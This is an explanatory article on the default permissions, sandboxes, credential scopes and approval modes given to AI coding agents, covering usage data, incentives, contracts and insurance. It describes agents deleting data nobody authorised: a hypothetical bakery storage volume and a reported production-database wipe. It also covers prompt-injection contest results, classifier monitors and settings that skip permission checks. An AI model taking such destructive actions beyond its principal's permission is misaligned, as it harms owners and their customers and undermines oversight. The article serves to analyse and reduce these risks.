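# Default permissions granted to the most capable model in AI agent deployments

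## What it means to give an AI agent access

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a web browser or a cloud service. In a chat window, a model's mistake usually affects only the text it writes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that when the model operates live software, the same mistake becomes a deleted file, a leaked secret or a lasting misconfiguration. The model can do this only if somebody has given it access, which means connecting it to the files or server involved. Whoever connects it also determines how much it can do through that connection, either deliberately or by leaving a setting unchanged.

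### How a model's text becomes an action

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, divides an agent into four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. A model without tools can read a receipt but cannot file the expense claim. The environment matters as much, because the same agent reaches different data, with different stakes, on a company laptop than on a private phone.

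The model itself runs nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, sets out the loop:

1. An application sends the model the user's request along with a list of tools and the inputs each tool takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. Ordinary software, on the developer's side or on Anthropic's servers, performs the operation.
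4. The result goes back to the model, which either requests another call or finishes.

When a developer writes a tool, the model sees the tool's description and the result of each call, but not the code that runs in between. Nothing in the agent loop requires anyone to tell the model how much that code can do.

When the operation involves an outside system, the software also needs a credential, which is a key, token or login that makes the system accept the request. One common type is the bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such tokens, defines it as a token that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can. A cloud host therefore cannot tell from the token alone whether the account's owner, an old script or an agent sent the request.

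Each credential has a scope, the set of operations and resources it covers. If a request exceeds the token's scope, the server should refuse it with the error "insufficient_scope". Jones and Hardt let each service define its own scopes, and no central registry exists. A customer can therefore get a token limited to one narrow job only if the service offers a scope that narrow.

### Capability, permission and effective access

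Capability, permission and effective access can differ widely. Capability is what a model can do when it has the tools and the time. Permission is what the agent's principal, the person or organisation it works for, has authorised it to do. Effective access is everything the agent's credentials and environment let it do, whether or not anyone intended it.

A bakery takes orders through a website that runs on a cloud host. The owner asks an agent to move the shop to a new web domain. The project folder contains a token that the owner created a year earlier while setting up the site. The host issues only one type of token, which gives access to everything in the account, so the token that lets the agent change the domain also lets it delete the storage volume that holds customers' orders.

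The owner's permission covers only the domain. The model's capability covers both operations, since deleting a volume takes just one short request, and its effective access covers both too. Suppose the domain change fails with an error message that mentions the volume. The agent assumes the volume is left over from an abandoned test and sends a request to delete it. The host checks the token, which is valid and allows deletion, and deletes the volume along with the orders stored on it. Every component worked as designed. The owner's limit existed only in the instruction to the agent, which the host never received.

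An agent can also have permission to do something without the access it needs. If the token had allowed only reading, the agent would have had permission to change the domain but no way to do it, which would have been only a nuisance. If the owner replaces the model with a stronger one, the agent's capability grows but its permission and token stay the same. Capability does affect how much of its effective access an agent can use. A weak model may never find the token in the folder, or may fail to work out the host's commands.

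Shajari (2026) argues on similar grounds in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that technical capability and legitimate access to a resource are not enough to justify letting an agent act. There must also be a judgement about what the agent should be allowed to do under present conditions. In the bakery, nobody was thinking about storage, so that judgement was never made for it.

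The blast radius of an action is the most damage it could do, given the agent's effective access. The bakery's agent had a small errand, but its blast radius was the whole account. An action's form is a poor guide to its blast radius. Chen and colleagues note that two sets of actions can look equally expressive and still differ greatly in blast radius, and that a single mouse click is high-risk if it confirms something destructive. Blast radius describes the worst case without accounting for how likely it is. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats both the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do as components of a deployment's risk.

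### Three settings that share the name "permissions"

"Limiting an agent's permissions" can mean changing any of three settings. One is the scope of the credential, which the outside service enforces.

Another is the sandbox, which is enforced on the computer where the agent runs and limits the files, networks and processes the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, lists three modes. In the first, the agent can only inspect files unless it gets approval. In the second, it can also edit files and run routine commands within the project's workspace. The third has no boundary. The sandbox's limits also apply to any program the agent starts, such as a test runner or a package installer.

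The remaining setting is the permission mode, which determines which actions the agent can take without asking the user. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code waits for the user's approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests in Manual mode. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. In "bypassPermissions" mode, nearly all actions run immediately.

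OpenAI describes sandboxing and approvals as "different controls" and gives each its own entry in the configuration file. A user can turn off every approval prompt and still confine the agent to its workspace folder, or remove that boundary and keep the prompts. Full access in Codex means removing both the boundary and the prompts. Anthropic also separates the two controls. The permission mode determines whether a tool call runs, and isolation determines what the call can reach while it runs.

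Neither of them alters the scope of a credential. Anthropic's advice for running Claude Code inside a container, a walled-off software environment, includes a separate check of which credentials and tokens the agent can reach from inside it. In the bakery, changing one setting at a time would have these effects:

| Setting changed | Token covers deletion? | Agent can contact the host? | Owner sees the deletion request first? |
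|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scope: a token for the domain only, if the host offered one | No | Yes | No, but the host refuses it |
| Sandbox: only the project folder and the host's address | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permission mode: a prompt before every command | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sandbox would not have prevented the deletion. Changing the domain requires contact with the host, and a sandbox that allows this contact also allows the deletion. It would have protected the owner's other files, but this mistake never put them in danger. The prompt gives the owner one chance to notice the mistake. If the owner clicks "yes", the token still has its full scope.

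Users often confuse these settings. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything. The sandbox confines only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools and any connected tool servers run directly on the user's machine. The products add to the confusion. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 describes a sandbox option that lets confined shell commands run without a prompt in any permission mode, so a user who turns it on as a sandboxing setting will also see fewer prompts. The option doesn't change the limits on file and network access.

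### The principle of least privilege

Long before language models, computer scientists had a rule that a program should get the least privilege its job requires. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a short note on an early shared operating system, credits the rule to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder gave it what became its standard wording in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

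A program or person with more access than the task needs is over-privileged. The bakery's agent was over-privileged from the moment it picked up the token, and would have been so had it changed the domain flawlessly. The rule makes no assumption about motive. A program without the power to delete storage cannot delete it by accident, or at an intruder's bidding either. (In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, incidentally, "capability" means an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to some object. That older sense, still current in computer security, is close to a credential and has nothing to do with how able a model is.)

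The rule is unusually hard to follow with agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with an app on an Android phone. The app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, the user can see the list at installation, and an analyst can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed code to check, and its purpose isn't set until someone types it in.

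In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, that the job is finished. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could not access the rest of GitLab or of the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different privileges. By then it has read text that strangers may have written, so it is risky to let the agent work out its own new limits. Wiping its memory would be secure, but the agent would lose everything it had learned about the task. Anyone who must grant access before knowing the task will be tempted to grant enough for every task that might come up.

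### Why the default matters more than the option

A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses another, and it can strongly affect how people use a system. Windows XP let people create accounts with limited rights, and Microsoft's security staff urged them to. Yet according to Microsoft's *Using a Least-Privileged User Account*, almost all Windows users did their daily work from an administrator account, partly because "Administrator" was the default type for new accounts. Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, said in eWeek's *Users Overlook XPs Non-Admin Security* that most users did not know they could set up any other type.

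The default then influenced how developers wrote software. Because most people ran with administrative rights, Microsoft explained, software makers could make their applications depend on those rights without meaning to (quoted in Pender, 2010, *Removing Admin Rights is (Still) the Safest Way to Run Windows 7*). Users who later switched to a limited account would find that some programs no longer worked, which gave them a good reason to switch back. Microsoft eventually added User Account Control, a feature meant to keep programs from using administrator rights unnoticed. *Malware Privilege Level vs. Infection Strength on Windows 7* (Thompson and Buedel, 2017) still described many users as doing everything from an administrator account, and cited a 2010 study in which most people did not use the feature correctly.

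Services on other systems had the same problem for a related reason. Unix, the operating system that much of the internet runs on, has a "root" account that can do anything on the machine. Many Unix programs will not install without it, according to *Data Protection and Security*, course notes from METU, a Turkish university. People who need to get something working take full access when the only alternative is too little.

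An agent that runs under somebody's login, or uses a token from somebody's folder, inherits whatever excess permissions that person had accumulated. Shajari argues that organisations could tolerate excess permissions among employees because professional judgement, supervision and the prospect of losing one's job kept their use in check. An employee may have the technical right to do something and still decide to ask a manager first. Agents have no job to lose, although training does give them some restraint. Anthropic, for example, puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. How far such restraint can substitute for a token with narrower permissions is an empirical question, and it matters most for the most capable models because people most want to let them work unsupervised.

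Anthropic has treated greater capability as a reason both to widen access and to withhold a model. The company reports that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. The company reasons that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while leaving capable agents unused now means giving up more. It also says that the possible damage only increases as capability and access expand, and in April 2026 it judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, too large for release.

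## What access agents are given in practice

An agent's starting access depends on the product, how someone launches it and, in some products, which model it runs. The table shows the starting settings of two widely used coding agents, based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex. The last row shows the most permissive setting a Codex user can choose.

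| How the user starts the agent | What runs without review | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal, newer model | Reading files, editing files in the working folder | A second model approves or blocks most of them |
| Claude Code in a terminal, older model | Reading files in the working folder, read-only commands | The user decides |
| Claude Code from a script | The same as for an older model | The software refuses them unless the developer has allowed them in advance |
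| Codex on the user's computer | Reading files, plus edits and commands inside the workspace with no network | The user decides |
| Codex with Full Access | Everything | (none left) |

### Claude Code gives newer models the freer default

Claude Code used to start in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, a model that Anthropic calls the classifier reviews actions. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the default on every plan, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor.

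Claude Code does not offer auto mode with Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 or the Claude 3 models. A session with one of these models starts in Manual mode, even if the user's settings specify auto mode. A user who has never chosen a mode and switches from Opus 4.5 to a current model therefore stops seeing most permission prompts.

The cut-off follows a model's generation more closely than its size. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, the supported models are Sonnet 5 and later, Opus 4.7 and later, the Fable models and Haiku 5.5. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, yet Haiku 5.5 gets the freer default and Opus 4.5, from a larger line, does not. The strongest supported models start in the same mode as Haiku 5.5, so they get no more access by default. Generation and capability are hard to separate, because a new small model may match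 a large one from a year earlier. The cut-off could just reflect which models Anthropic has tested with the classifier.

Even the newest model starts in Manual mode in two situations. The first is when a script runs Claude Code without setting a mode, even though there may be nobody to answer a prompt. The second is when an organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data, although its users can still switch to auto mode.

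Auto mode's default rules let Claude install the packages a project declares and push code to most branches of the project's repository. Claude may also read the project's .env file, where developers often keep keys, and send each key to the service it belongs to. The classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to domain records, and the deletion of any stored resource that Claude did not create and the user did not name. The last rule covers the bakery's storage volume. The rule on domain records might also delay the errand until the owner approved the specific change.

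The new default affects the agent's behaviour as well as the prompts. Anthropic says auto mode encourages Claude to carry on with a task and ask fewer questions, unless the user's instructions call for questions.

To skip Claude Code's permission checks altogether, the user must enable bypassPermissions when starting the session and, the first time, accept a warning. A project's own settings file cannot turn the mode on, so a downloaded repository cannot enable it without the user's knowledge. Even in this mode, Claude Code asks before running a command it recognises as deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. Version 2.1.311 added a variable, CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS, that removes this prompt too.

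### Codex starts inside a workspace

Codex relies more heavily on its sandbox. It can edit files and run commands in a workspace made up of the current folder and the computer's temporary folders. Some folders in the workspace stay read-only, including .git, which holds the project's version history, and .codex, which holds Codex's settings. If a folder has no version history to restore from, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

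Codex's protection is weaker for connected apps because it depends on whether an outside tool's developer has labeled destructive calls. Codex always asks before making a destructive call that has this label.

The cloud version of Codex treats credentials more strictly. It runs in a container managed by OpenAI, which makes the user's stored secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. The agent has no internet access unless the user enables it. The bakery's agent would not have had access to a hosting token stored this way.

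Full Access removes the sandbox and the prompts. It also switches web search from an index that OpenAI maintains to live pages, which increases the agent's exposure to prompt injection (instructions hidden in content that the agent reads).

As of September 2026, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language page of its documentation, still advised users to start with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In the ChatGPT desktop app, Full Access and Auto-review appear in the menu only after users enable them in the settings. Under Auto-review, a second model decides on requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to the default mode between late October and 18 November. The 18 November release fixed faults that gave agents more access than their settings indicated, because permission updates and child threads (subtasks split off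 from the main one) lost their sandbox restrictions.

Codex also varies its default permissions by model, giving narrower access to those OpenAI classes as cybersecurity specialists. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this change, which OpenAI released on 5 August and which then applied to GPT-5.6 Cyber. When a user selects one of these models, Codex sets the session to workspace-only editing with approval on request, overriding the user's earlier settings. OpenAI also screens people who apply to use its cyber models.

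The change is modest because workspace editing with approval on request is already the ordinary default, so the reset affects only people who had chosen something looser. Unlike the ordinary default, the reset replaces the user with Auto-review as the reviewer where Auto-review is available. Users can apparently still ask for full-disk access, since OpenAI strengthened the warning they see when they do. Even so, OpenAI made the starting point more cautious because the model was more skilled in one area.

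### OpenClaw advises the best model for any agent with tools

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps. Its documentation page *Prompt injection* tells users to pick the "latest-generation, best-tier model for any bot that can run tools". For those who must use a smaller model, it recommends read-only tools, minimal access to files, a sandbox for all sessions, and no web access unless they tightly control what the agent reads. Users who follow this advice will give the strongest model the widest access.

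The advice is about attackers, and OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest in which participants made 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents across 41 scenarios. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

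Among Anthropic's models, resistance to attack rose with capability, but the largest and smallest models were less than one percentage point apart. The gap between companies was much wider, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a top-tier model. These figures support checking how a particular model performs under attack more than they support buying the top tier. They also don't measure mistakes agents make when not under attack, such as deleting a volume nobody mentioned.

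OpenClaw recommends enforced limits, even with a strong model, wherever the user could not accept the damage an attack might do. It notes that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten leading defences more than 80% of the time. But sandboxing, one such limit, is off by default, so the agent's commands run on the machine that hosts OpenClaw unless the user turns it on. Any agent can also message any other unless the user lists the permitted pairs. A user who follows OpenClaw's advice to use a strong model but keeps these defaults has that model working directly on the host, limited only by the approval rules and tool restrictions.

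### What users choose

Many Claude Code users had moved away from Manual mode by June 2026, before auto mode became the default, according to Anthropic's data. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. About 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

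The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. The 62% includes both users who clicked once about a harmless command and users who bypass every check daily. Anthropic also published the data to argue for auto mode, so it had a reason to stress how little protection the prompts were giving. However, the figures record what people did in the product and do not depend on their memory.

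Many of the allow-rules have almost no limit. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow every command that starts with an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. A rule for "python" matches only the start of the command, and the rest may be code that deletes a folder or calls a cloud host. A user who adds the rule to stop prompts about running tests also lets the agent do nearly anything else without asking.

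Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. On the first reading, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. On the second, about a quarter of all active users wrote one this broad.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed all commands beginning with "python", but gives no percentage. In Codex, such a rule lets the command run outside the sandbox without an approval prompt. One user's configuration always allowed "codex exec --yolo", which let Codex start another Codex session with no sandbox or approvals.

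These people worked at the company that makes the product, so inexperience with AI probably doesn't explain the behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues attribute it mainly to frustration. In their illustrative example of 10,000 agent actions, 720 would have had to wait for the user in manual approval mode. Anthropic's users approved 97% of the prompts they saw.

Claude Code's new default, auto mode, is looser for users who used to read every prompt but stricter for those who had a rule allowing any Python command, because it suspends allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code. Users who had set bypassPermissions as their default keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch, so the change may not reach many of the users with the widest access.

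In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, university researchers surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found a similar mixture of caution and routine approval (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Of these developers, 53% said they restrict their agents' access, and 63% said they require approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. This was most common for using the internet, outside services and connected tools (36%) and least common for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%). The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

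How much autonomy developers give their agents seems to depend more on personal habit than on the task. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing or planning, explained only 2.1%. Under least privilege, access, at least, would follow the task closely.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not make up for it with other safeguards. Wu and colleagues tested 110 combinations of an activity and a safeguard and found no significant link between autonomy and use of the safeguard in any of them. More autonomy was often associated with less careful approval. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

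### What organisations report

Organisations also give AI access centrally, through accounts and roles that no single developer chose. Teleport, a company that sells access controls, surveyed 205 leaders, and 70% said that AI gets more access than a person would. This figure reflects respondents' judgement rather than a count of each account's permissions. Teleport also reported an incident rate of 76% where AI had more access than it needed, compared with 17% where it had only the access it needed.

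Incidents were about four and a half times as common where agents had excess access, but this is a correlation and could have other explanations. Organisations that use AI heavily may grant it more access and also have more occasions for something to go wrong. Careful organisations may limit access and also test their systems better, in which case the testing could account for some of the difference. Companies may also examine their permissions after an incident and discover that they were too wide, while companies without an incident never look.

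Teleport has a commercial interest in one of these explanations because it sells the remedy. Its figures may still be correct, but confirmation from a source without that interest would make them more convincing.

Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Frequent users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, and for how each person was recruited. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly such knowledge is associated with approval without close review, fell only slightly, from 3.02 to 2.76. The researchers still did not interpret the link as causal.

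A narrower credential limits what a mistaken agent can do, as it would have in the bakery. But the Teleport figures are not enough to estimate reliably how many incidents an organisation would avoid by narrowing access.

### Whether the strongest model gets the widest access

The usage data do not show whether the most capable model usually gets the most access. Anthropic's figures do not separate users by model, so they cannot show whether people bypass checks more often with Opus than with Haiku. OpenAI's finding about Python rules is not broken down by model either. Wu and colleagues report how developers choose models and how they restrict access, but they report the two separately. So far, the evidence that the most capable model usually gets the most access consists of product rules such as Claude Code's list of supported models, written advice such as OpenClaw's, and individual cases.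 Codex's treatment of its cyber model is evidence against a general rule.

Stronger models could end up with more access without anyone deciding that they deserve it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of developers matched the model to the difficulty of the task. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, by Choudhuri and colleagues, in which people accepted more autonomy from AI on demanding tasks. If the same people do both, they will use stronger models for hard tasks and give those models more autonomy.

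Some working habits would give the strongest model less access, such as saving it for planning and letting a cheaper model edit files and run commands. Wu and colleagues found that 41% of developers use different models at different stages, such as planning and implementation. They also found that fewer developers gave agents a high degree of autonomy in planning (34%) than in any other activity.

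To settle the matter, someone would need to record, for a large number of sessions, the model, the permission mode, the sandbox and the scope of every credential the agent could use. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably supply the first three for their own products. The scopes would be harder to collect, because each outside service defines its own and the agent's software may not have a record of what a token covers.

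## Who gains from wide access and who bears the loss

Developers who loosen an agent's permissions usually gain, and their employer, the model's vendor and the platforms the agent connects to often gain too. Vendors' contracts leave most of the losses from a serious error with the customer, and some fall on people who never chose to use an agent.

### What each party gains

Tight control takes up developers' time every day. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, often has three or four Claude Code sessions open at once and does not want to "sit there and click approve all the time". *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an agent that Zhou started at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). If it had needed approval for a command at 10:15, it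 would have sat idle until morning.

Narrow credentials also take time to set up, while a token already in the project folder works immediately. The developer has to work out which operations the task needs, check whether each service offers a matching scope, and create and store the tokens. Many services offer only coarse tokens, as the bakery's host did, and nobody can list in advance what an open-ended task will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends authorising each tool call as it happens, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. This removes the need to predict, but somebody has to build the system that makes the decisions.

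The developer's employer has paid for the model and wants a return. An expensive model is worth its price mainly on long, difficult tasks that a cheaper one would fail. These tasks tend to involve more systems, and one missing permission can stall the job. Companies are also under pressure to show results. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. A manager who has to justify the bill has a reason to remove restrictions that slow the agents down.

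Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. When it published this figure in August 2026, auto mode was not yet the default on those plans, so many of these users had probably chosen it. They may already have been more productive, or had work that was easier to automate. If they already shipped 15% more than their colleagues before switching, auto mode would account for a rise of only about 9%. Pull requests also vary in size and value. Comparing the same users before and after the default changed would be more informative, and a randomized trial would be better still.

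Auto mode does not provide broad credentials, so even if it caused the whole 25%, the figure would be evidence only for the benefit of fewer interruptions.

Vendors gain because autonomy helps them sell the product. A customer who must approve a command every few minutes gets little extra value from a model that can work for hours, and Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to make models such as Claude Opus 5 more practical for long jobs. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Customers who pay by usage are charged for the text the model reads and writes, so longer runs bring in more money. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's revenue growth and points to customers using more agents for more steps.

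Anthropic's interest in wide access has limits. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so longer runs use more of Anthropic's computing power without automatically bringing in more revenue. Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's work, and it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use). It could also lose customers after a widely reported accident.

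Platforms such as cloud hosts compete to be easy for agents to use. A host that makes customers define ten scopes before an agent can deploy a website may lose business to one that requires a single key. Finer scopes also cost money to build and support. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the host Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers before an agent wiped the production database of one customer, PocketOS. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

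### When access is worth granting

A party that considers only its own interests will grant wide access when

B > qL

Here B is what the party gains from wide access compared with the next narrower option. q is the chance of a serious error that the narrower option would have prevented. L is only the part of the resulting loss that this party bears. Multiplying q by L gives the party's expected loss, the average it would lose if it made the same choice many times.

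Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, described nearly the same rule to Vorwerck. He weighs the time saved against the mistakes the agent could reasonably make and how catastrophic they would be. He uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure.

The same rule applies to everyone affected as a group, with B as the total gain and L as the total loss. The person who decides can reach a different answer from the group's if they receive a larger share of the gain than of the loss.

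Suppose a company sells appointment software to dental clinics. A developer there can give an agent an administrator key to the production system for three months, or spend time setting up a narrower one. The wide key saves the developer $500 worth of time and annoyance and lets the agent do extra work worth $1,500 to the company. There is a 1% chance that the agent uses the extra access to destroy the appointment database. If that happens, the developer loses some weekends and perhaps a promotion, the company has to rebuild the data and pay refunds, and the clinics lose bookings.

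| Party | Gain (B) | Loss if the error happens (L) | Expected loss (qL) | Worth granting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $500 | $10,000 | $100 | Yes |
| Company | $1,500 | $250,000 | $2,500 | No |
| Clinics | $0 | $140,000 | $1,400 | No |
| All together | $2,000 | $400,000 | $4,000 | No |

The developer gains $400 on average, while the three parties together lose $2,000. The developer would grant access whenever q was below 5%, but the group benefits only if q is below 0.5%. When q is between 0.5% and 5%, a self-interested developer would grant access even though it leaves the group worse off.

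If a safer model reduced q to 0.3% and nothing else changed, the expected loss would be $1,200 and access would become worth granting for the group as a whole. The clinics would still lose $420 on average unless the company shared some of its gain with them, for example through lower prices.

Developers rarely know q. An accident happens on average once every 25 years at 1% per quarter, and once every five years at 5%, so a developer who has used a wide key for a year without trouble has learned very little about which figure is right. The rule also counts a 1% chance of losing $250,000 as equal to a certain loss of $2,500. A small company that could not survive the larger loss should be more cautious.

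Companies can make the two decisions more similar by controlling production credentials centrally, so that the person who grants access also answers for the company's losses. Punishing developers after an accident would increase their own losses, but it would not restore the clinics' bookings.

### What the vendors' contracts cover

The customer's contract with the vendor limits how much the customer can recover after a failure. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and for deciding where a person should review the model's output. They limit liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect damages, which include lost profits, revenue and data. Anthropic promises to defend customers against outside claims only if they concern intellectual property.

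If the dental software company had paid Anthropic $30,000 over the past year, it could recover at most $30,000 of its $250,000 loss, and only if it first showed that Anthropic was liable. The exclusion for lost data might reduce the amount to almost nothing.

Individuals have less protection. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover plans such as Claude Pro, users are responsible for all "Actions" Claude takes for them. The terms limit Anthropic's total liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Under the same terms, users should not rely on Claude's actions without independently confirming their accuracy. If someone leaves an agent running overnight, a deletion may be permanent by the time they check the results in the morning.

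Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users likewise decide what access and authority to give agents, are responsible for what the agents do, and must provide oversight that suits the possible consequences. An older, undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* limits liability to 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Loyal Agents compared the consumer terms of four AI products, classed all four as implicitly leaving the risk with the user, and found that paying for a higher tier made little difference.

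Platforms have also added terms about agents to their contracts. The hosting company Vercel changed its terms in June 2026 because developers now regularly give AI tools direct access to their infrastructure. Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) make customers responsible for anything done by an outside tool they connect, including charges it incurs without their knowledge. Vercel explains that it cannot determine afterwards which actions a customer knew about. Customers are also responsible for actions taken by Vercel's own AI features. GitLab's *AI Functionality Terms* exclude all liability for actions its AI features take when running on a customer-supplied model, or limit it to $1,000 where the law does not allow a full exclusion.

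There is a reasonable argument for terms that leave the loss with the customer. The customer chooses the credential and knows what is at stake, while the vendor may not be able to see what the credential covers. Such terms also give the customer a reason to narrow access. If vendors had to pay for every accident, they would have to raise prices for everybody, including careful customers.

But customers control only part of what affects the loss. The vendor trains the model and chooses the default mode, and the platform decides which scopes exist. The bakery's owner could have kept the token out of the project folder, but had no way to get one that covered only the domain. The host could have offered one, though terms like Vercel's would give it little financial reason to. The bakery's customers had no say in any of this, and they would have to complain to the bakery because they have no contract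 with the vendor or the host.

### What insurance covers

A company can insure against part of its loss. Until recently, many general liability, professional and cyber policies did not mention AI, and insurers covered losses involving it because nothing excluded them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and reports that it is ending. One reason is that AI can repeat an error thousands of times before anybody notices, which produces many claims at once.

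In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers file with state regulators to use the new forms. Filing permits an insurer to add an exclusion, so the number of filings does not show how many customers have lost cover.

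These exclusions apply to general liability policies. The costs of a deleted database, such as system recovery and lost business, are closer to what cyber policies cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber policies are written for losses caused by a particular security event, such as unauthorised access. An agent can do the same damage with access that the company deliberately gave it, and then there may be no such event.

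The bakery's case would be hard to classify because the agent used a valid token to delete something the owner had never authorised it to touch. The deletion was authorised if the insurance policy defines unauthorised access by the credential, but if the policy goes by the owner's instructions, the deletion was unauthorised and the policy might pay.

Most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal. QBE, for example, still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions, and some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. Such decisions would include many confident errors, in which an agent takes a wrong action without signalling doubt, checking or asking.

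Companies therefore cannot be sure whether they are covered. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' wording still does not mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers such as Marsh have an interest in keeping policies broad enough to sell, but disputes over unclear wording would hurt customers too.

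Insurance could eventually improve access decisions. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk. An insurer with that information could charge more for an agent that holds an administrator key, so the company's premium would reflect part of the expected loss. For now, insurers have few past claims to base such prices on.

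### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro outage

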